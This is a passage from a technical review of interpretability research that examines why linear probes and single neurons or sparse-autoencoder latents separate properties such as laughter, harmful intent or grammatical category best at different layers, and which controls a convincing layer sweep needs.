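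Other recent studies use only dense probes across the layers. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) looked for directions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones in four model families. In Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, the best directions reached a ROC-AUC above 0.92 in the early layers and stayed near the maximum after that, much like the laughter probe in CosyVoice 3. The choice of layer mattered much only in Qwen2.5, where the ROC-AUC dipped markedly.

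Probe scores do not plateau for every property. In Gemma-2-2B, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* found that scores for truthfulness peaked around the middle of the network, while toxicity and sentiment became established later. Scores for reasoning fell below their starting level between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15.

On the sparse side, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) used autoencoder latents to detect harmful requests without labelled examples, training a new autoencoder at each layer it tested. The ROC-AUC scores varied much more between layers:

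| Model | Default layer, middle to late | Other layers tested |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.956 | 0.785 to 0.924 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.966 | 0.842 to 0.932 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.828 | 0.940 at layer 8, 0.963 at layer 12 |

Compared with the flat curves for harmful intent, this looks like the contrast in CosyVoice 3, where the whole-layer probe was steady across layers but the single latent was not. But the two studies used different models and data, and the second study's detector is not a single latent. It also had no labels to learn from, which alone might make it more sensitive to the layer. The Gemma-4-26B results do show that a rule like "use a layer just past the middle" can fail badly for latents.

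The location of the most specific latents also varies between models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) counted latents that respond to a single token. In GPT-2 Small, 331 of the 364 it found were in layer 0. In Gemma-2-2B, the distribution depended on the family of autoencoders. With one family, no layer had more than 6% of these latents, and with another, most were in later layers. The study used different methods to identify the latents in the two models, which may explain part of the difference between them.

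Later layers can have more units for a property even as those units become less specific to it. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) matched autoencoder latents to concepts in an eight-layer language model. The number of latents that were selective for some concept rose from 4 in layer 1 to 147 in layer 7, but the latents became less exclusive. At layer 2, a latent's average precision for its main concept was 0.135 higher than for its second-best concept. By layer 8, this difference had shrunk to 0.068.

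## Why would the best layers differ?

At least five mechanisms could make a linear probe and a single unit do best at different layers. A probe's score may reach its maximum early and stop reflecting changes in later layers. Properties may overlap in ways that a probe can correct for but a single unit cannot. The network may need more layers to separate a property from others that usually accompany it. Several narrow units may replace one broad unit. The last layers may rearrange information to suit the output. Different mechanisms may matter most in different models, since *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) finds that the most useful layer depends on the task, the method of reading the layer, the architecture and the training objective.

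### The probe reaches its ceiling

A linear probe needs only one direction along which positive and negative examples differ. Suppose scores along this direction follow a bell curve in each group, with averages d standard deviations apart. The earlier formula for a single noisy unit then gives a ROC-AUC of Φ(d/√2). This is 0.76 for d = 1 and, to three decimal places, 1.000 for both d = 5 and d = 10, so the groups could be twice as far apart in one layer as in another with the same rounded ROC-AUC.

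When accuracy is close to 100% at every layer, chance can decide which layer looks best. If a probe's true accuracy were 99% at every layer, a test on 200 examples would produce two errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The probe could easily make no errors at one layer and four at another.

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) showed that image classifiers keep reorganising their categories in layers well past the point where probes almost stop improving. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained to sort pictures into ten categories, probes reached 98% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7. In the remaining layers, which the paper calls the tunnel, pictures in the same category moved closer together and the centres of the categories moved further apart. The number of directions with substantial variation fell to about the number of categories.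 *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes something similar in ResNet152. Probe accuracy for telling animals from objects levelled off around layer 124, but a clustering method still found structure in later layers that the probe scores did not reveal.

If probe accuracy levels off because it has reached its ceiling, it should level off at a later layer when the task is harder. Masarczyk and colleagues' results for ResNet-34 fit this prediction. Probes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 20 with ten categories and at layer 29 with a hundred.

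A plateau may last to the end of a transformer because later components read the residual stream through linear maps. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that any property read through a linear map must lie in the same subspace in every context. Their theorem assumes that the property is linearly decodable, so their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, but replaced the usual linear output layer with an MLP. The model was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time. The probe succeeded with some other random initializations, so the MLP allowed a form that was not linearly decodable but did not require one. A linear output layer requires only a readable subspace, which a property can have without having its own unit.

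The ceiling explains why a probe may have no clear best layer. It doesn't explain why the scores of single units rise and fall.

### A probe can cancel interference between properties

Suppose a layer has two units. Laughter adds 1 to the first unit and nothing to the second, while music adds 1.2 to the first and 1.6 to the second. The two directions overlap, and the four possible kinds of clip look like this:

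| Clip | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − 0.75 × unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laughter | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Music | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Both | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1 |

Unit 1 is higher for music alone than for laughter alone. If the four kinds are equally common, unit 1 has a ROC-AUC of 0.75 for laughter, and unit 2 is no better than guessing. A dense probe with the weights in the last column removes the music exactly and scores 1.00.

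Two units can represent two properties separately, but under superposition they would have to represent more. Suppose wind noise adds −1.2 to unit 1 and 1.6 to unit 2. The same probe would then score a windy clip with laughter at −1.4 and miss the laugh. No pair of weights can detect laughter while cancelling both music and wind. A probe on a layer that represents more properties than it has units can therefore cancel only some of the interference, but it will still score well if the rest is rare in the test data.

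This mechanism explains low-scoring neurons more easily than low-scoring latents. A sparse autoencoder's encoder also computes weighted sums, so training could in principle give a latent the same weights as the probe. If overlap causes a latent's low score, the autoencoder must have failed to undo that overlap.

If superposition causes the gap, the gap should be widest at the layers that store the most properties per dimension. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate this number from a sparse autoencoder. They compute each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and then

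F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy networks that represented 20 features with five neurons, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights.

In Pythia-70M, F grew in the early layers, shrank in the middle, grew again and then fell at the end. Laughter's top-1 score in CosyVoice 3 followed a roughly similar pattern. It was low at first, high in the middle, low at layer 20 and higher again at layer 23. But Pythia-70M is a six-layer text model, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. Bereska and colleagues also call their analysis exploratory.

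### Separation may take further computation

Texts in French are often about France, so a probe trained on ordinary texts could use a text's language to predict which country it is about. The probe could therefore score well on a layer that does not yet represent country separately from language. Later layers might then compute the country in a form that is the same in every language. A researcher can detect this change by training a probe under one condition and testing it under another, for example by training on French texts and testing on German ones.

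Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, ran such a test on Llama and Qwen models. The models were given nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq" and had to answer "left" or "right" to each. From time to time, all the correct answers were reversed without warning. A model that has inferred the reversal from one mistake should answer the other words correctly straight away. Zeng and Wang called sessions in which the models did this "inference present" and compared them with sessions in which they did not.

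They then tested whether a probe for the hidden rule, trained on two of the words, also worked on the other two. The probe's accuracy on the new words increased with depth, and in the higher layers it was 0.916 in sessions with inference and 0.814 in sessions without. In contrast, probes could already read the word's identity almost perfectly from the lower layers onwards, and in a form that carried over between the two rules.

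These results support the idea that some properties need more layers than others to become separate. However, ordinary decoding accuracy for the hidden rule was also highest in the higher layers (0.922 with inference and 0.843 without), so the rule was easiest to read in the same part of the network where it was best separated. RAVEL comes closer to showing a delay for a single property, because interventions could control a city's country several layers before they could do so with few side effects.

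Zeng and Wang also trained models to keep the direction for each variable the same across conditions. Doing this in the higher layers raised accuracy after a reversal by 0.206, compared with only 0.048 in the lower layers, which was not statistically significant. The separated form therefore seems to help the model do the task. But their measures describe directions in a whole layer, not single units.

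A theoretical argument also supports a gradual improvement. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives that properties should become more abstract, and so generalise better to new conditions, in layers closer to the output. It reports this trend in open transformers and between two successive areas of the macaque visual system.

Later layers do not always separate concepts better, though. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fitted a cone of directions, limited to a range of vector lengths, around 50 examples of each concept. It then tested equal numbers of new positive and negative examples and scored each layer by the share of positives among those inside this region, so 0.5 meant no separation. In several image encoders, the score rose sharply near the final layers. In the text model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it generally fell with depth, most clearly for concepts defined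 by particular words. A linear probe might still separate two groups that occupy the same cone, so a low score does not imply low decodability.

### Several narrow units may replace a broad one

A middle layer might have one latent for laughter, and a later layer separate latents for giggles, chuckles and loud guffaws. Suppose m latents each fire on a different 1/m of the positive examples and never on a negative one. Each latent then fires on a share p = 1/m of the positives and q = 0 of the negatives, and the earlier formula for an on-or-off latent gives

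ROC-AUC = ½(1 + 1/m) = 0.5 + 0.5/m

The sum of the latents is active on every positive example and on no negative ones, so it ranks them perfectly:

| Number of latents, m | ROC-AUC of one latent | ROC-AUC of their sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

All of these latents respond only to laughter, so a layer can score badly on the top-1 test without being entangled. Laughter's score of 0.695 at layer 20 of CosyVoice 3 is between the values for two and three latents.

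*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found splitting among latents for the first letter of a token in Gemma-2-2B. At layer 0, one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". A probe that used both detected the letter much better than a probe that used one, whereas a second latent hardly helped with the letter "N". The paper counted a split whenever adding one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. By this measure, latents split more often in dictionaries with fewer active latents.

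There is less evidence that splitting increases with depth. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) linked latents in adjacent layers by how strongly their activity correlated. Many continued into the next layer almost unchanged, some approximated logical combinations of earlier latents, and some became more specialised. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found 540 latents in Llama 3.2 1B that were specific to one language, mostly in the middle to late layers. Latents shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Splitting would produce this order, but the counts don't show that the narrow latents replaced the broad ones.

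An autoencoder trained for sparsity may split a property across several latents even when the layer stores it in one direction, as in the earlier example of three latents for two properties. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) shows that adding a latent for the combination of two properties always lowers the number of active latents.

### The last layers may prepare the output

A language model's final layer has to predict the next token, so units in the late layers may represent the model's upcoming output instead of its input.

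Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for this change in the weights, without running any text through the model. They compared each latent's encoder weights with the model's input embeddings to find which input tokens would activate it most. They also passed its decoder weights through the output layer to find which tokens the latent would make more likely. They checked whether the top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "cold", "chilled" and "frozen".

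In Llama-3.1-8B, many latents in early layers responded to a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the network. The share of latents that predicted a coherent group of output tokens started near zero and rose to over half at the last layer. In Gemma 2 models, coherent latents were common at both ends of the network and rarer in the middle. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Gemma's use of the same matrix for input and output tokens, which makes it hard to distinguish alignment with input tokens from alignment with output tokens.

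To check the predictions about output, they set individual latents to zero on texts that strongly activated them. The model's raw score for the latent's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. The median change was only 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison latents, which fired at the same position but had no coherent group of tokens. The intervention doesn't test the input side, so the evidence that early latents recognise input tokens comes mainly from the weights.

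A late latent that promotes particular output tokens may be a poor detector of a property of the input, even if it promotes those tokens cleanly. Specializing in output tokens could also cause splitting. A speech model might replace a latent for laughter with several latents that each promote different speech tokens and are each active in only part of the laughter.

Preparing the output may also make a property harder for a whole-layer probe to read if the next prediction does not depend on that property. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026), a study of Greek sentences, probes for sentence type did best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the final ones. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) also infers a change from an abstraction phase to a prediction phase, based on how well each layer's activations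 predict the brain activity of people listening to language. In CosyVoice 3, however, whole-layer probes for laughter, emotion and accent stayed at the ceiling through the final layer, so any output preparation in the last layers did not make these properties unreadable.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* complicates a simple division into early layers for words, middle layers for meaning and late layers for output. The researchers trained a linear map at each layer to recover the embedding of the current input token. The late drop in the map's accuracy, described earlier, is consistent with preparation for output, but the dip around the middle of the network needs another explanation. Meaning did not simply replace wording there, because scores on sentence classification and retrieval also dipped at 40–60% of the network's depth. Those scores recovered later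 and were usually highest in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. All of these measurements used whole vectors, so they do not show in which layers single units are cleanest.

### How to tell overlap from splitting

Adding units to a probe one at a time does not distinguish superposition from splitting. In the laughter and music example, the best single unit had a ROC-AUC of 0.75 and two units together reached 1.00, but a property split equally between two latents gives the same scores.

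A useful check is whether the units fire together. Suppose two latents are each active on half of the laughing clips. If laughter has been split between them, they should never fire on the same clip. They should both fire on about a quarter of the clips if they are independent, and on half if they respond to the same laughs. This check works best with latents, which are zero most of the time. For neurons, a researcher would first have to choose a threshold for what counts as active.

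Negative examples also help distinguish splitting from overlap. Latents that have split a property should not fire on them, while overlapping units should fire on some of them, because each also responds to other things. The "social security" neurons in Pythia clearly overlap, yet three of them were enough to detect the phrase, so a quick recovery in accuracy does not prove splitting. A slow recovery is more informative, because it rules out a neat division between two or three latents.

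Training larger dictionaries on the same layer provides a further check. Bereska and colleagues tried this on small networks with a known set of tasks. When the sparsity penalty was weak, the estimated number of features kept growing with dictionary size, which they interpret as splitting by the autoencoder. The number levelled off under a stronger penalty. If laughter's latents multiply whenever the dictionary grows, the divisions probably come from the autoencoder rather than the layer.

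### Which mechanisms can operate together?

All five mechanisms could operate in the same network. The ceiling affects the probe's score, while the others mainly affect the units, so the ceiling can occur alongside any of them. A score that rises and then falls, like laughter's in CosyVoice 3, may well result from two mechanisms. Further computation could improve single units up to the middle of the network, and splitting or preparation for output could make them worse afterwards. Superposition could produce both the rise and the fall, but only if the layers became less crowded towards the middle and more crowded later. Overlap and splitting can coexist in one layer, though they have opposite implications for whether a given pair of latents fires together.

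The ceiling explanation has the most direct support, because Masarczyk and colleagues measured both the plateau and the later reorganisation in the same networks, but they did not score single units. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition deliberately in toy networks, and Chanin and colleagues observed splitting in individual dictionaries, but neither result shows why a unit's score would change from layer to layer. Zeng and Wang's training experiment and Liu and Deng's interventions are also causal tests, but they test how a representation affects the model's behaviour. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of the four unit-level mechanisms makes the best layer for a probe differ from the best layer for a single unit when both are scored on the same property. Layers 16 and 20 of CosyVoice 3 would be a good place to start, because the whole-layer probe scores 1.000 for laughter at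 both. A researcher could compare how many latents it takes to detect laughter at each layer and whether those latents fire on the same clips.

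## How much of the gap is created by the measuring tools?

The measuring tools could create some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much. A probe's best layer can change with the scoring rule, and a latent's score depends on the dictionary as well as on the layer. Most of the evidence comes from studies of either decodability or disentanglement, not both, and several of them did not compare layers.

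### Shuffled labels and selectivity

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may score well because it has learned the task rather than because the layer represents the property. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a *control task*. To test a part-of-speech probe, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

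Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used a version of this check in a layer sweep of ten text models. They tested 58 properties of words, including frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. At every layer, a linear regression predicted each property from the activations for 4,000 words. They scored it by R² on words held out of training, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. They then shuffled the values among the words, repeated the procedure, and computed

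selectivity = R² with real values − R² with shuffled values

For each property and model, they recorded which layer did best. This is how often the best layer was in the last fifth of the network:

| Models | Best by R² | Best by selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders, such as BERT, which read the text on both sides of a word | 29.7% | 7.4% |
| Decoders, which read only the text so far | 0.5% | 0.9% |

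In the encoders, the choice of score often determined whether a late layer looked best. One reason is that the curves were fairly flat. Over the last fifth of the layers, R² averaged only 0.027 below its value at the best layer, so a small change in the score could move the peak a long way.

Selectivity may not be the better guide here. The R² with shuffled values was always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, so subtracting it raises the score. Suppose an early layer has an R² of 0.45 with real values and −0.20 with shuffled ones, while a late layer has 0.50 and −0.05. The probe predicts the property better from the late layer, but the early layer has the higher selectivity, 0.65 against 0.55. This would be a fair correction if overfitting had lowered both of the early layer's scores equally. But selectivity here doesn't test for memorisation as Hewitt and Liang's control task does, because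 the held-out words are new to the probe and it can't have memorised their shuffled values.

Whether the words appeared in context also mattered. When Tikhomirova and Wulff gave the models single words without context, the peaks were later and more pronounced. When the words were in sentences, selectivity stayed at 80–90% of its peak through large parts of the network.

### Why can a probe read random features?

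A layer with many numbers can make a property linearly readable even if training never shaped the layer to represent it. Take the earlier example of a layer that holds two yes-or-no properties, *a* and *b*, from which no linear probe can tell whether the two differ. Suppose the next layer keeps both numbers and adds a unit that happens to compute ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. Then

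a + b − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match, so a linear probe now succeeds, although no unit represents the difference. With enough random nonlinear units, some weighted sum will come close to almost any smooth function of the input.

In a simulation, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*) passed two hidden values through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 outputs, a linear probe recovered the two values almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network.

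Reversing the prediction distinguished the two networks. *Reverse predictivity* is the share of the variance in the activations that a linear regression can predict from the known properties. With 1,024 outputs, it was about 0.2 for the random network. It was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for one trained without the penalty. The probe's R² was 1.000 for both trained networks, so probe scores did not distinguish them.

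Real networks were somewhere in between. Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3-B/16, an image model with 768 numbers in its output vector, on drawings of people and animals. A probe for the figures' positions had an average R² of 0.88, against 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Reverse predictivity was 0.18, against 0.02. Training raised both scores, but most of the variation in the activations was still unrelated to the positions.

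Tuning the probe's penalty on large weights, instead of fixing it in advance, doubled the random network's score from 0.33 to 0.66. A fixed penalty puts activations that vary little at a disadvantage, because a probe needs larger weights to use them. Comparing layers with one fixed penalty could therefore favour those whose activations vary more, even if the property is equally easy to read from the others.

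Kutluozen and colleagues found that the two scores can move in opposite directions, though they did not sweep layers. Between the smallest and largest DINOv3 models they tested, the probe's R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The same could happen between layers. But low reverse predictivity does not prove entanglement, because a rare property would explain very little of a layer's variance even if it had a clean latent of its own. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse autoencoder is better at detecting such properties.

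### Correlated properties

A probe can also succeed by reading a correlated property, as with French texts about France. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of grammatical categories. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so a probe could identify the word and infer the category from it. A layer sweep for grammatical category might then show where word identity, rather than category, is easiest to read.

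Their *encoding probe* also predicts activations from properties, but it uses several sets of properties at once. For speech models, these cover acoustics, speech sounds, speaker identity, syntax and word meaning. The researchers measure the share of variance the full regression leaves unexplained, then remove one set, refit and measure again. If the unexplained share rises without syntax, syntax contributes something the other sets do not. If it doesn't rise, the apparent syntax signal may come entirely from the words.

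The encoding probe puts different properties on a common scale, which decoding scores do not. In wav2vec 2.0, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its own best layer. Those figures don't show that the speaker has more influence on the activations, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Using the encoding probe, Shen and colleagues found that syntax and words contributed independently in both text and speech models. The speaker's effect varied strongly with the model's training objective and the dataset.

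An encoding probe can separate two properties only if they sometimes occur apart. It could not separate laughter from the source collection in the CosyVoice 3 sweep, because every laughing clip came from one collection and every neutral clip from another. The probe also measures each property's contribution to the whole activation, so it does not show how many units carry that property.

### Is the layer worse, or the dictionary?

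Disentanglement measurements usually use a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer. A top-1 score can therefore fall because the layer is more tangled or because its autoencoder learned a worse dictionary. A worse dictionary may explain the drop at layer 20 of CosyVoice 3.

Reconstruction errors can be more serious than they look. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the effect of replacing one layer's activations in a language model with reconstructions from a leading autoencoder of the time. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that reporting losses on the usual linear scale hides the extent of this damage.

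One common measure of quality can also mislead when researchers compare layers. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, define it as

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. Suppose H is 2.0 and zeroing one layer raises the loss to 10, while zeroing another raises it to 4. A score of 0.975 then means that the reconstruction adds 0.2 to the loss at the first layer but only 0.05 at the second. The two dictionaries have the same score, although one does four times as much damage.

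A dictionary also depends on chance and on its training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different latents. According to another study it cites, the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they fall in groups that together span much the same directions in each training run. If so, these latents may matter little for a top-1 test, unless they represent the property being tested.

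Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents in the 5-million-token dictionary had a close match in the 500-million-token one, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens. Although most individual latents changed, the accuracy of the best single latent on a standard set of concepts was broadly the same at every amount of data.

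This makes a large fall in a top-1 score less likely to be an accident of training. But Ghosh and colleagues used one layer per model, and a score covering many concepts can stay steady while the score for one of them varies a lot. Reproducibility may also differ between layers, as it did in Aparin and colleagues' HuBERT dictionaries.

### Absorption

*Absorption* occurs when a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general latent should cover. Karvonen and colleagues explain it with one latent for tokens that start with "S" and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short". But the autoencoder can represent the word with one fewer active latent if it adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent. The general latent then fires on words that start with "S", except "short" and any other words absorbed in the same way.

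Unlike splitting, which divides a property into recognisable parts, absorption leaves a latent that seems to represent the whole property but fails to fire on an irregular set of examples. For a latent that is either on or off and never fires on negative examples, the earlier formula gives a ROC-AUC of 0.975 if other latents have absorbed 5% of the positive examples, and 0.80 if they have absorbed 40%. The layer could be equally well organised in both cases.

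To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for a token's first letter on the residual stream and use k-sparse probes to find the main latents for that letter. They then look for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but the main latents miss. Such a token counts as absorbed if another latent points slightly in the probe's direction and supplies at least 40% of the activation's component in that direction. An earlier test by Chanin and colleagues removed latents and looked for effects on the output. That test fails in later layers once the model has moved the first-letter information to another token. The revised test works at any layer, so researchers could use it to check whether absorption explains a fall in top-1 scores in later layers.

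Absorption also varies with the type of autoencoder. It was highest in standard ReLU autoencoders. Among the larger dictionaries, it was lowest in *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In the other types, absorption tended to worsen as the dictionary grew. Two sweeps of the same model could therefore give different curves if they used different autoencoders.

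The current SAEBench dictionaries cover only layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so they do not show how absorption or any other score changes with depth. But Karvonen and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on Pythia-1B with autoencoders trained on a copy with random weights. The autoencoders for the trained model scored significantly higher on nearly all the tests, so autoencoders do not simply impose the same structure on any activations they are trained on.

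The exception was a test of whether removing the latents for one class damages only that class's probe. Probes on the random network were much less accurate to begin with, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that this can make the comparison misleading. They designed most of their tests to compare autoencoders on the same model, and differences in probe accuracy may also make scores from different layers hard to compare.

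### Scoring what else a unit carries

Absorption and dictionary quality affect whether one latent is enough to detect a property. Disentanglement also requires that the latent carry nothing else, and measuring this has its own problems. One existing score for image models encodes the pictures that activate a latent with a separate image encoder, then averages the similarity between the resulting vectors. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows that the score depends heavily on the encoder. An encoder that gives all pictures similar vectors will give every latent a high score. Scores were always highest with CLIP, whose vectors for different pictures had an average similarity of 0.52. They were lowest with DINOv3, where the average was 0.07.

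The same problem would affect a layer sweep if a researcher scored each layer's latents using that layer's own activations. Layers whose activations all point in similar directions would seem to have cleaner latents.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no separate encoder. For each pair of pictures that activate a latent, they count the latents active on both pictures and divide by the number active on at least one. The latent's score is the average of this ratio over the pairs. Because the score compares pictures only through the dictionary, latents that fire on almost everything would raise the scores of all the others.

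### What if neurons are the right units?

A researcher could avoid dictionary problems by using the network's own neurons. The usual objection is that neurons are polysemantic, but in late 2026 researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in Anthropic's Fellows programme argued that neurons are more interpretable than the field had assumed.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, to zero at each step. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these connections into *modes*, or roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model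 used the descriptions to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an earlier essay by Cammarata from the same company, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron *poles* in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the share with one main job depends on the neuron's depth, the cut-off for weak activations and what counts as one thing.

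The Fellows report *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses on what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron that adds only one concept can still fire in unrelated contexts. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It would be a poor detector of either subject, even though its output has one clear meaning.

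In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons usually did worse at this than classifiers trained with labels, but they steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

The claim that few neurons matter at each step also depends on how one counts them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted between experts. The reply did not test this in the model Goodfire had studied.

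None of these headline figures tracks a single property layer by layer, but they suggest several ways that changing the unit of analysis could change which layer appears to separate a property best. Neurons show what a layer computes, while latents of the residual stream also show what earlier layers wrote to it. If neurons in layer 8 detect laughter and write that signal to the stream, a dictionary at layer 12 could still have a clean laughter latent, even if no neuron in layer 12 responds to laughter.

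The advantage of latents over the stream's own coordinates can also shrink with depth, as it did in Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries. Suppose the best coordinate for a property has a ROC-AUC of 0.75 in an early layer, 0.90 in a middle layer and 0.88 in a late layer, while the best latent in each layer scores 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88. The middle layer then separates the property best if we measure coordinates, but the early layer does if we measure latents.

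Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. A top-1 test also counts the weak activations in between, so it could give a low score to a neuron that is clean in those top and bottom ranges. If weak activations are messier in some layers than in others, leaving them out could change which layer scores highest.

The network's design can also matter. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. After some changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. A loss of separation in late layers may therefore be specific to an architecture rather than a general effect of depth.

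### What would a convincing sweep control for?

First, the dictionaries need to be of similar quality. A researcher could train several at each layer, varying their size and number of active latents, and compare top-1 scores between those with the same explained variance and a similar effect on the model's loss. In CosyVoice 3, one could also train a worse dictionary at layer 16, with an explained variance of 0.82 to match layer 20's. If laughter's top-1 score then fell from 0.929 to about 0.7, dictionary quality could account for the whole drop between layers 16 and 20. If the score stayed above 0.9, poor reconstruction alone would be an unlikely explanation.

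Researchers should train each of these dictionaries from several random starts and report the range of scores for every layer. It would also help to report which latent scores best in each run, since the score can stay stable even when the best latent changes.

Shuffled labels are useful on both sides of the comparison. For the top-1 test, the researcher should repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of latent, because the best of many useless latents can score well by chance. Suppose the researcher picks the latent with the highest ROC-AUC from 16,384 independent latents that carry no information about a property, and reports its score on the same clips. The chosen latent would score about 0.57 with 500 clips in each class, and around 0.85 with 20.

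Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of a probe's score comes from the input and the architecture. The copy needs its own dictionaries and probe tuning, given how much the probe's penalty changed Kutluozen and colleagues' baseline. If probes could read laughter just as well from an untrained CosyVoice 3, the plateau from layer 8 onwards would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

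Positive and negative examples should come from the same data source. Each speaker should appear in both classes, but only in the training data or only in the test data.

The position of the peak also needs an error bar. The researcher can resample the recordings many times with replacement, score the layers on each sample and count how often each layer scores highest. In CosyVoice 3, laughter's top-1 score was 0.005 higher at layer 16 than at layer 12. If that were the true difference and its sampling error were 0.01, layer 16 would score higher than layer 12 in only about 69% of repeats. When several layers are practically tied, reporting their range is more honest than naming one as the peak.

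Tikhomirova and Wulff use a steadier summary, the *centre of mass*, which is the average layer position weighted by how far each layer's score exceeds the lowest score. But it can hide differences between the curves being compared. For the ROC-AUC scores for laughter in CosyVoice 3, the centre of mass is layer 14.1 for the whole-layer probe and layer 13.3 for the single latent, although the probe's curve stays at its ceiling and the latent's drops sharply after layer 16. A sweep therefore needs to show both curves in full, with error bars on the gap between them at each layer.

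## Does the model use a property at the layer where it is easiest to read or best separated?

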